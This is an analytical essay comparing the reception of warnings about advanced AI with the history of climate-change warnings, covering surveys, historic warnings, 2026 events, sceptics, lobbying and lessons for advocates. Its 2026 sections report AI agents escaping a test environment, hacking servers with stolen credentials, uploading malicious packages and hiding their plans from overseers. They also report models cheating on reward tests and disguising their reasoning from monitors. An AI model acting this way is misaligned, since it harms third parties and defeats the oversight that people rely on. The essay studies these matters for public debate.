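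Combining specialists and other researchers in one figure can hide a disagreement between them. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom specialise in safety, and that 80% of the specialists and 30% of the others want limits on advanced AI. A survey would find 80% support among specialists, 30% among everyone else and 35% across the whole field. A journalist could accurately write that most experts want limits or that most do not, depending on which group they counted as experts. Publishing the results for each group avoids this problem.

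The 50-point gap shows how much the answer depends on which experts are asked, but it does not prove disciplinary gatekeeping, since one group may know more. To measure gatekeeping, a researcher would have to keep the argument the same and change only the named author. Half of a group of machine learning researchers could read a safety argument attributed to a fellow engineer, and the other half the same text attributed to a philosopher. Any consistent difference in their ratings would be due to the named author's field. Historians cannot run this test on the meteorologists who heard Callendar, so they can only infer from remarks like Simpson's how much Callendar's profession mattered.

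The same problem affects comparisons between experts and the public. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of adults in general. Pew chose its experts from authors and speakers at AI conferences, and most of them were men. Of these experts, 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected a positive effect, so the figure for a group with equal numbers of each would have been about 50%.

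### Volunteers, ministers and companies

In a Pew survey published in September 2025, 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Climate surveys are a reason to interpret these answers cautiously. In the 2000s most Americans told pollsters that they supported action on climate change, yet they ranked it far below the economy and terrorism, and large majorities opposed raising the price of fossil fuel. Politicians who act on public concern about AI may therefore lose votes for it.

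Experiments leave out most of these pressures. Volunteers typically read one message, with nobody to contradict it, and give their opinions minutes later, whereas a minister hears from scientists, companies and the finance ministry, and has to defend a decision for years. Dablander and colleagues tried to measure more than opinions by letting participants give part of a possible $100 prize to an environmental group, but those participants had much less to lose than a politician who could lose their seat for closing a coal mine.

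Ministers also have advisers who can correct them, while a volunteer who misreads the emissions graph does not. Carter's science adviser, for example, explained how long carbon dioxide stays in the air. The stock-and-flow experiments are therefore better evidence of how voters will judge a policy than of whether a well-advised government will understand the problem.

Companies differ from volunteers even more, because a manager's private belief may have little effect on what the firm does. Exxon, for example, publicly attacked science that its own researchers had confirmed. An AI executive could likewise put the risk of catastrophe at 10% in a survey and continue as before, because he expects rivals to build the same system if he stops. To find out what would change his decision, a researcher would have to study what happens to companies that slow down.

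## How warnings about advanced AI have been received

It is possible to say who noticed the warnings about advanced AI, who disbelieved them, and who accepted them but did little. It is too early to say that people have discounted them, because nobody knows yet whether the warnings are true.

### From Turing to the call for a ban

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing told an audience that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He proposed no precautions. Most of his critics denied that a machine could think, so they had no reason to ask whether a thinking machine would be dangerous. Others preferred not to consider the possibility, an attitude Turing had called "heads in the sand" in 1950. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) still lists this attitude among the common objections.

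In 1960 Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that machines would produce destructive results too fast for anyone to stop them. Within months the computer pioneer Arthur Samuel published a refutation in the same journal, arguing that a machine has no will of its own and produces only what people have put into it. This only partly answered Wiener, who was worried that people would put in the wrong thing.

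In 1965 I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would be the last invention they ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The warning was easy to miss because it was in the proviso, and for decades few AI researchers paid attention to it. In 2009 a panel of their main professional society did consider it, and reported "overall skepticism" about both runaway self-improvement and large-scale loss of control. The panel attributed such views to "futurists and science-fiction authors", although Good was a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes. That looks like a dismissal of outsiders, but the panel had also reviewed earlier writing on the subject, so its doubts may have come from the arguments.

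The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a much wider audience in 2014 with *Superintelligence*, a book about AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field. The next year Andrew Ng, who had helped to start Google's deep learning team, argued that it was too early to worry about evil AI, comparing it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yampolskiy answers that making such machines safe might take longer than building them, which is the argument Frank Press made to Carter about replacing fossil fuel. AI has also advanced much faster than Ng's comparison implied.

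Advocates have also practised gatekeeping. Yampolskiy calls most AI researchers "wrong experts" on safety and compares them to a cement specialist advising on where to put emergency exits. He makes a better point about motives when he recalls that some senior researchers were uneasy about a paper on deliberately malicious AI because it might hurt the field's funding.

By 2023 warnings about advanced AI had drawn wide attention. That May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics called it an advertisement or a distraction from the harm AI was already doing. Governments discussed the danger at international summits, and the companies continued to build more powerful systems. The statement contained no specific measures, so its signatories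 could carry on as before without contradicting themselves.

A second, more specific statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The heads of the three companies did not sign, and no government adopted the ban. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had rejected the idea behind the ban that April in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world as electricity and the internet did, and they object to treating it as "akin to a separate species".

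### The break-ins of summer 2026

Until 2026, people who warned about losing control of AI had few examples from outside the laboratory. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a test environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in search of information they needed for a task.

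More disclosures followed. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) lists four break-ins by Anthropic's agents and one by Meta's. In September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had also hacked a German wiki and RubyGems, which supplies code to programmers throughout the software industry. The researchers who discovered the RubyGems attack said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials. OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign".

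OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR's report in late August was more alarming than the first disclosure. About 1,200 agents had taken part. They had built hidden message boards, where they planned the break-in and then how to cover it up, and had left tens of thousands of messages. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She doubted that another warning would be as clear, because later agents might be better at hiding what they had done.

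In Philip Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell blames OpenAI's security. By her account, the company had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. She says the engineers could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been paying attention.

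Mitchell explains how the agents got out, while Cotra is more concerned with what they did next. Better security would have prevented the attack, but poor security does not explain why the agents tried to conceal it. However, the agents were pursuing a task that people had given them, and "50% of the way" is an impression, not a measurement. The incident supports the third step of Carlsmith's argument, that safe systems are much harder to make than systems that merely look safe. It is weaker evidence for the fourth, that systems will seek power, and it does not show that people would permanently lose control.

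In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter calling for ways to slow down automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that, partly in response to these concerns, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated the incidents. But the pauses did not change the companies' plans for long. On 28 August OpenAI began to train a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

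### Coxon's resignation

On 7 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked in AI for about three years, mostly at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but felt they must build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as careful.

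*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the post passed 150 million views within days. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time people who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that the company had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said companies continue anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, also saw a meaningful risk.

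A senior Pentagon official disbelieved the warning and called it a "doom loop", whereas the US government shelved the climate warnings in 1983. Some politicians were more receptive, and Coxon's post led to new demands for regulation in Washington. In February, *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) had argued that much of the political left treated AI as something to hate, mock and ignore. By September, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was telling the BBC that only a "moron" would ignore experts who gave such warnings.

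In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball asks why Coxon, a junior researcher, had such an effect when his claims were not new. He suggests that the public was already uneasy about AI, and Coxon's post was enough to set off a reaction. The break-ins, which gave Coxon a recent example to point to, and the support from his colleagues probably helped too. All of this happened within about six weeks, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

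### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

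Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the policy, the messages and how OpenAI treated similar breaches by other staff. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage warnings. The three researchers fear that colleagues will now be less willing to disagree openly about safety, and employees who are unsure what the rules allow may well say nothing.

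### Fears about unreleased models

In November, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people described the debate to her. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

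They gave two technical reasons. First, developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Mills's sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

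Mills's story cannot show how common these fears are. Her two dozen unnamed sources are a small fraction of the companies' staff, and worried people have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. The companies' replies are more informative, because neither told her the problem was imaginary. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It had already delayed the training of one recent model to improve security.

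Those replies are unlike anything Exxon said in public in the 1990s. Outsiders still cannot check whether a delay was long enough, because only the AI company's staff know what the model can do.

### What governments have said

International bodies and some governments took the warnings seriously in November. According to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries on 23 November to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, though he cannot compel them to do so.

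Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to alert one another to serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web, the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, home to most of the world's leading AI developers, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

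China's government has not ignored the danger. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that runaway self-improvement could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but it is evidence that Chinese leaders have heard the warning.

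If governments do no more than this, they will have shelved the warnings, but it is too soon to conclude that they have. At the beginning of December, the Paris Call was less than a month old and Guterres's deadline was almost a year away.

### The sceptics' case

Ball, a science writer, thinks journalists and politicians have too readily assumed that the people who build AI know best about its dangers. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed" in the news. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack, which anyone could have read about. Nobody seems to have asked Hubinger how he arrived at 10%, a figure Ball thinks came "out of thin air". Ball also notes that eminent AI researchers make doubtful claims in other fields. The Nobel laureate Demis Hassabis, for example, dismayed drug developers by forecasting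 that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so.

Ball's argument is strongest against Hubinger's 10% estimate, which depends on how governments, armies and rival companies would respond to dangerous AI. Hubinger's job gives him no special knowledge of that. The argument is weaker against Hubinger's statement that Anthropic does not know how to control superintelligence, or Marks's that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", because those are claims about their own work. A reader can accept those claims without accepting the 10% estimate. Ball's remarks about Coxon's age and rank are irrelevant, as Simpson's remark about Callendar's profession was.

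Ball also objects that the industry has taught people to describe AI as a force of nature. METR called agents "coordinators" and "recruiters", and news stories said they had "gone rogue". This language shifts attention away from the company that ran the test. The criticism of the language is fair, but it does not count against the warning, since OpenAI can be responsible for an agent it failed to control.

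Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that AI companies have a financial incentive to warn about their own technology. OpenAI and Anthropic needed investors to value them at a trillion dollars or more, and warning that AI could end civilisation implies that it is powerful enough to do routine office work. He thinks such a warning can be both sincere and good for business.

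But Coxon had little to gain. He told Axios that he left two months before he would have received his shares. Turing, Wiener and Good issued their warnings before there was an AI industry to promote. Serazio's own research also suggests that fear is a poor way to sell AI to the public, since the seventy or so television commercials he studied promoted efficiency and opportunities for entrepreneurs. Warnings of extinction may impress investors more than customers, but they also give governments a reason to regulate the companies those investors are buying. A motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true, and people on either side can have one. In 2021 Yampolskiy argued that AI researchers would play down the danger to protect their careers, as tobacco and oil companies had done.

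Serazio points out that people have heard such warnings before. In March 2023, Elon Musk and many AI researchers called for an immediate pause in developing more powerful systems, and no catastrophe followed. The lack of a catastrophe since then is weak evidence that the danger is small. If the risk were 10% per decade, spread evenly, the chance of getting through three and a half years without a catastrophe would be 96%, and it would be even higher if most of the risk came later, from more capable systems. The lack of a catastrophe is stronger evidence against claims made in 2023 that one was imminent.

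Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes the more basic argument that "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term since the 1950s and covers unrelated technologies, from protein models to translation software. If so, a forecast about "AI" in general is meaningless. Advocates can answer by naming the technology they mean. The 2026 warnings are mostly about agents built on large language models, which are definite enough to test.

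Critics also commonly complain that talk of extinction helps companies draw attention away from present harms such as fraud and deepfakes, as the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe has suggested. In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no sign that such talk made readers less concerned about present harms.

The most developed alternative to the advocates' view accepts that AI will transform society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly but argue that its effects will come more slowly, because people and organisations have to change first. AI might discover a drug in a week, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with answers a computer can easily check, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended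 tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. If that gap lasts, AI will not soon take over AI research and accelerate its own progress.

They expect capable models to remain widely available, so they want institutions that can withstand attacks and mistakes, and call this resilience the most neglected defence. They criticise both AI executives and some of the industry's opponents for assuming that everything depends on how capable the models are.

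Slow adoption of AI protects people less against attacks than against disruption. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and they could do so without Hugging Face adopting them first. Kapoor and colleagues would also expect AI to do well at hacking, because an agent can easily check whether it has got in. They could reply that computer systems therefore need better defences. They would then agree with Coxon about much of what to do first, but disagree about whether any defence would hold against a system more capable than the defenders.

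### Lobbying and elections

AI companies and their investors are spending heavily on politics. Much of the money goes through super PACs, American political groups that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

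Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) compares this spending to earlier campaigns by oil, drug and cryptocurrency companies. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) uses official election records to trace where the super PACs' money went. AI companies also lobby officials directly. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which makes AI chips, spent 61% more on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent more on lobbying than any other large technology company.

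| Spending in the United States | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts to political groups by AI companies, executives and investors before the 2026 midterm elections | More than $180 million | Campaign Legal Center |
| AI super PACs' spending on 68 seats in Congress | $79 million | Stan |
| The two networks' spending in primaries | $50.7 million | Sledge |
| Lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, July to September 2026 | About $7.5 million | POGO |
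| Lobbying by Meta, July to September 2026 | $5.9 million | Gold |

The rows overlap, so they do not add up to a total, and the election figures combine money for and against regulation. In the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. This contest shows that an advocate quoted by POGO was wrong to say that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

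The spending achieved little in the general election. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and the experts he interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

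Because the benefits of regulation are spread across the public, the theory predicts that companies will outspend the public, and they have. But it does not predict that a leading company, Anthropic, would pay for a campaign for stronger rules. Anthropic may believe its own warnings, or it may expect regulation to hurt its rivals more than itself, and the spending records are consistent with both explanations.

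### What news reports can show about causes

Most of the evidence about 2026 comes from news reports, which reliably show what happened, in what order, and what reasons people gave in public. Historians of the climate debate waited decades for the memos and minutes that showed what officials and executives told one another, and the equivalent files on AI are still private. OpenAI's records, for instance, might show why it began training a more powerful model four weeks after the July letter. The only explanation available now is a general one from Marks, who works for a competitor.

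Election results are even harder to interpret. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day that most Republicans backed by AI money lost. Sledge attributes the anger to data centres and the threat to jobs, so the results may not show support for the people warning about extinction. A voter who dislikes a noisy data centre nearby may think Coxon's warning is absurd.

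News reports also favour dramatic events. A researcher who resigns in protest makes headlines, but the thousands who think the danger is manageable do not, which can make alarm seem more common inside the companies than it is. Alarm may also seem less common than it is, because frightened employees who want to keep their jobs do not make headlines either. News reports also miss warnings that nobody notices. If a manager never opened a sound technical warning from an engineer in 2026, reporters would probably not know about it, just as few meteorologists knew of Hulburt's paper in 1931.

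## Which causes of delay apply to AI, and what advocates can do about each

AI risk advocates mostly use the history of carbon dioxide to answer optimists. In 2020 the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that if AI improves gradually, people should notice dangerous behaviour well before it becomes catastrophic, and would hopefully stop building systems that kept behaving that way. Carlsmith, who quotes him, thinks this is too optimistic and cites climate change as a precedent, since emissions kept rising long after governments were warned.

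Carlsmith gives three reasons why early failures, which he calls warning shots, might not be enough. Developers may see a problem and be unable to solve it. If they penalise a system for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would catch. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will detect, so visible failures could become rarer while the danger grows. And some developers will carry on because they think the risk is small or worth taking.

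Events in the summer of 2026 give each of them some support. People noticed and investigated the break-ins, as Garfinkel expected. But OpenAI began training a more powerful model about a month after it disclosed the first break-in.

### Objections to the comparison

Carlsmith concedes that AI could cause harm faster and more directly than carbon dioxide does, and that the harm could be easier to trace. These differences should make governments respond sooner. A flood is hard to trace to one company's coal, whereas OpenAI's agents left behind tens of thousands of messages when they broke into Hugging Face.

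Yampolskiy argues that denial of AI risk could delay action, as denial of climate change did, and he compares a sudden jump to superintelligence to the world warming by 100 degrees in a week. He accuses sceptics of rejecting the "scientific consensus" of the AI safety community. But many people joined that community because they were already worried, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among climate scientists. Yampolskiy accepts that the evidence about future superintelligent systems is weaker, and that "skepticism" is a fair word for doubts about them.

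Critics also point out that Arrhenius started from physical measurements, while warnings of AI catastrophe depend on contested reasoning about systems that nobody has built. Price replies that this is a difference of degree, citing the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its last launch in 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol argued for hours that the cold could make the seals on the booster rockets fail. Their managers agreed at first, then overruled them under pressure from NASA, and seven people died. The engineers had no large statistical trials to cite. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while NASA's engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, so its engineers' rough estimate was far closer.

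Price's example shows that expert judgement can be worth acting on without good statistics, but not that current estimates of AI catastrophe are sound. Boisjoly's team had designed the system they were worried about and could explain how it would fail, whereas nobody has a design for a superintelligent machine. A better reply is that researchers can now measure some of what the argument relies on, such as how often AI agents deceive the people monitoring them. They cannot yet measure how likely such behaviour is to end in permanent loss of control. Charney's highest estimate of warming was three times his lowest, while the estimates of the probability of extinction from AI in the previous two sections range from 0.38% to more than 10%, a factor of over 25.

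Vaden Masrani, a critic of long-range forecasting, thinks the two problems are different in kind. In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, he uses an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict what people will discover, so nobody can predict the course of history. A well-known example of why discoveries can't be predicted is that someone in the Stone Age who predicts the wheel, and explains what a wheel is, has already invented it. Masrani adds that climate forecasts use physical laws, which always hold, while AI forecasts extend trends, which can stop.

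Masrani was answering Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had written that the two problems differ "in degree but not in kind" because forecasters use both laws and trends for each. The climate record supports Daniel. Physics determines how much a doubling of carbon dioxide warms the planet, but the date of the doubling depends on how much fuel people burn, and Arrhenius got that badly wrong. Masrani is right that AI forecasters have nothing as dependable as the logarithmic rule, but his claim that it is "completely nonsensical" to predict human-level AI within fifty years is hard to defend after the progress of the past two years.

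Popper's argument also counts against reassurance, because if nobody can predict inventions, nobody can promise that researchers will invent a way to control advanced AI in time. Popper did accept predictions about what will happen under certain conditions. For example, an advocate can predict that if developers reward systems for passing tests, and the systems get better at telling which cheating will go unnoticed, undetected cheating will rise. Researchers can test this without predicting any inventions.

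Some objections come from people who work on climate change. In *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine*, Prideaux (2026) describes friends excitedly discussing a 10% chance of extinction from AI when recent floods in Nepal had already faded from the news. This complaint is about how people divide their attention, so it could be fair even if the warnings about AI are accurate. But McKibben, who has written about the greenhouse effect for nearly forty years, takes the AI warnings seriously in *A human environmentalism* (2026).

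The comparison is therefore not evidence that advanced AI is dangerous. It can still help explain delay, because officials can postpone decisions about carbon dioxide and AI for the same reasons. The table shows whether each cause applies to AI and how well the evidence supports the lesson drawn from it.

| Cause of delay | Does it apply to AI? | Lesson for advocates | Support for the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
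| Uncertain timing | In part: the expected delay is years, not generations | State mechanism, timing and harm separately | Evidence from old forecasts |
| | | Publish in advance what would change your mind | Mostly analogy |
| | | Do not announce proof too soon | Evidence from two cases |
| Diffuse benefits | In part | Aim at a few companies and find allies with a lot to lose | Theory, and the comparison with ozone |
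| Disciplinary gatekeeping | Largely reversed | Recruit critics from the fields that doubt you | Mostly analogy |
| Faith in self-correction | Yes | Fund long series of measurements | Evidence for climate, analogy for AI |
| Commercial interest | Reversed in what some companies say, but not in what they do | Ask for outside checks, not promises | Evidence from company files, untested for AI |
| No agreed remedy | Yes for the main danger, less so for first steps | Ask for a specific action | Evidence from ozone and from experiments |

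### Uncertain timing

Estimates of when carbon dioxide would warm the world ranged from about a century to three thousand years, which made it easy to postpone a decision. Dates for advanced AI also vary a lot, but the people giving the warnings mostly think in years. Hubinger's estimate covers one decade. Bryant (2026) reports in *The Perfect Apocalypse* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. An official who believes this cannot leave the problem to a later generation, and discounting over so short a period barely reduces the weight given to the harm.

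The short timescale also means that governments would have less time to act between convincing evidence and the harm, and that advocates could lose credibility quickly. For example, if agents have not taken over the internet by March 2027, critics will probably say Amodei predicted they would, although he did not.

Advocates can reduce this risk by making separate claims about mechanism, timing and harm. With invented numbers, they might look like this:

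- **Mechanism:** rewarding AI systems for passing tests teaches some of them to cheat and to hide it.
- **Timing:** there is a 30 to 60% chance that by the end of 2029 AI agents will be able to run on stolen computers for a month without anyone noticing.
- **Harm:** if agents can do this, there is at least a 5% chance that people will permanently lose control of them.

If advocates separate their claims about mechanism, harm and timing, a reader who rejects the claim about harm can still accept the mechanism. If the predicted agents don't exist by 2030, only the claim about timing has failed. Callendar's theory might have kept more support if he had separated the physics from the recent warming trend in this way. The drawback is that the message becomes less dramatic, and journalists may still quote only the most frightening part.

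Advocates should also publish in advance what would make them more or less worried. Exxon's scientists did something similar when they estimated when warming would become detectable, which later made it easier to judge the executives who denied it. Advocates who do this may later have to announce that they are less worried, which could disappoint their donors and supporters.

Advocates also need to choose the warning signs carefully. Because capable systems may hide their failures, a fall in detected misbehaviour could mean that the systems are misbehaving less or that monitors are missing more. Suppose monitors catch 200 serious violations by AI agents in one year and 100 the next. Researchers also plant fake violations to test the monitors, which catch 80% of the fakes in the first year but only 20% in the second. If real violations are as easy to detect as fakes, the estimated number of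 real violations has risen from 250 to 500. If agents hide their violations better than researchers do, the true numbers are higher.

Finally, advocates should not claim proof too soon, as Callendar did when he said that carbon dioxide had already warmed the climate. Cotra's "more than 50%" remark about the Hugging Face attack carries a similar risk, because a few years of milder incidents would make it look foolish. Advocates would be safer describing what happened, what it shows and what further evidence would show more. But they can also be too cautious, as NASA was when it promised silence after its failed ozone warning in 1992. If they wait for complete proof that AI can cause a catastrophe, they may not get it until one happens.

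### Diffuse benefits

The benefits of limiting carbon dioxide were spread across the public, while fuel companies stood to lose money. This imbalance was probably the main cause of delay after 1988, once governments were negotiating limits. AI companies also have more at stake in any one rule than an ordinary citizen does, and they spend far more on lobbying. The Daily Herald reported that Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois called many politicians in Washington "captive to special interests" when he signed an AI safety act in July 2026, but a politician's accusation isn't evidence about why Congress has failed to act.

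The problem is smaller for AI in two ways. If the warnings are right about timing, most of the people prevention would save are already alive, including voters, ministers and AI executives. And only a few companies can afford to build the most powerful systems, so a rule can target them without affecting millions of businesses. Chlorofluorocarbons also had few manufacturers, and governments limited them much sooner than carbon dioxide. However, AI has hundreds of millions of users who would notice if it improved more slowly or became more expensive, and each country can still leave restraint to the others.

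Advocates should therefore aim their requests at the few largest developers and look for allies who would each lose a lot from an accident. Banks, hospitals, insurers and sites such as Hugging Face have more reason to campaign for safer agents than a member of the public does. The theory of collective action supports this advice, but nobody has tested it on AI. These allies may also be satisfied with better protection against hacking and lose interest in the larger danger. A rule for large companies also leaves out small ones, whose systems may become dangerous later as computing gets cheaper.

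### Disciplinary gatekeeping

Sir George Simpson doubted Callendar partly because Callendar was not a meteorologist, although meteorologists also ignored Hulburt, a professional physicist. Some AI researchers, seemingly including the 2009 panel, have dismissed warnings in a similar way. Yampolskiy's list of sceptical arguments includes the complaint that AI safety researchers do not write code.

By 2026 this had largely reversed. McKibben notes that many of the people who fear extinction work for the leading companies or have recently left them. Sceptics now more often complain that the public trusts insiders too much. Some advocates also discount outsiders. Yampolskiy objects to psychologists, web developers and "professional atheists" who comment on AI safety. He thinks a lack of formal training should count heavily against an opinion, but that rule would also have justified the meteorologists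 who discounted Callendar.

Insiders know how their AI systems behave, but the argument for catastrophe also depends on subjects they have not studied. Computer security experts can judge whether an agent could keep running for long on stolen machines. Economists can estimate how quickly businesses would hand over important decisions to AI, and people who study organisations know how often companies ignore internal warnings. Advocates could pay a critic from each field to attack one step of Carlsmith's argument, and publish the result whatever the critic concludes. They should choose critics who have already disagreed with them in print, because friendly reviewers would persuade few people.

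The climate record offers some support for recruiting critics, because Bolin and Eriksson made Revelle's account of the oceans easier to understand. But they did so on their own initiative, and one example is not enough to show that recruiting critics works. Optimists and pessimists about AI have already worked together for months without reaching agreement. The main drawback is that critics may find a serious mistake, which would embarrass the advocates but keep everyone else from acting on a bad argument.

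### Faith in self-correction

For decades, scientists assumed that oceans and plants would absorb any extra carbon dioxide. Many people similarly assume that developers will correct AI before it does serious damage. Mitchell and LeCun have each given reasons to think that people can stop a system that goes wrong. Yampolskiy's list of objections includes two similar claims: that people can always turn a system off, and that the problem is so easy it will solve itself.

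This cause applies to AI, although the belief is better founded than it was for the oceans. People learn from accidents, and companies fix faults that embarrass them. But, as with the oceans, the speed of correction matters more than whether correction is possible. Developers may be able to fix every failure they find and still fall behind if new systems introduce failures faster than they can fix them.

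Nobody can tell whether this is happening without repeated measurements, and those can easily be cut short. Keeling's Antarctic series lasted just long enough to show a rise in carbon dioxide. For AI, researchers could measure every six months how long agents misbehave before someone notices, what share of planted violations monitors catch, and how often a fault returns after developers train it away. The funding should last at least ten years and come from someone other than AI companies.

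AI is harder to measure than carbon dioxide. Bommasani and colleagues report that AI models can often detect when they are being tested, so a good result may not reflect how they behave at other times. Tests also become less useful once models score very high, because there is little room left to record improvement. FrontierMath has nearly reached that point. To measure AI consistently over time, researchers would have to keep some tests secret and run each new test alongside the old one for a while to link the results. This would cost more than Keeling's instruments did, and companies could withdraw the access it would depend on.

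### Commercial interest

Exxon's executives publicly disputed science that the company's own researchers had confirmed, but they did so mostly after 1988, so their denials cannot explain the earlier delay. Yampolskiy expected AI companies to behave similarly. Some now do the opposite, and Amodei gives the public more alarming warnings than most governments do. Steffen (2026), in *Is AI digital coal?*, thinks AI differs from fossil fuel in this respect, and asks readers to imagine Exxon boasting in 1972 that its oil would melt the ice caps. Steffen, who advises people on preparing for climate change, suspects that some people in AI describe the worst cases because it makes their expertise or their companies seem more valuable.

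The companies' actions are less unusual. They still compete to build more powerful systems, partly because of commercial pressure, as Marks says. Commercial interest has not made every company deny the risk, but it gives them all a reason not to slow down.

Advocates gain more by asking for evidence that a company cannot easily control, such as tests by outsiders and reports from legally protected employees, than by arguing about whether an executive is sincere.

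### What California learned from the oil companies

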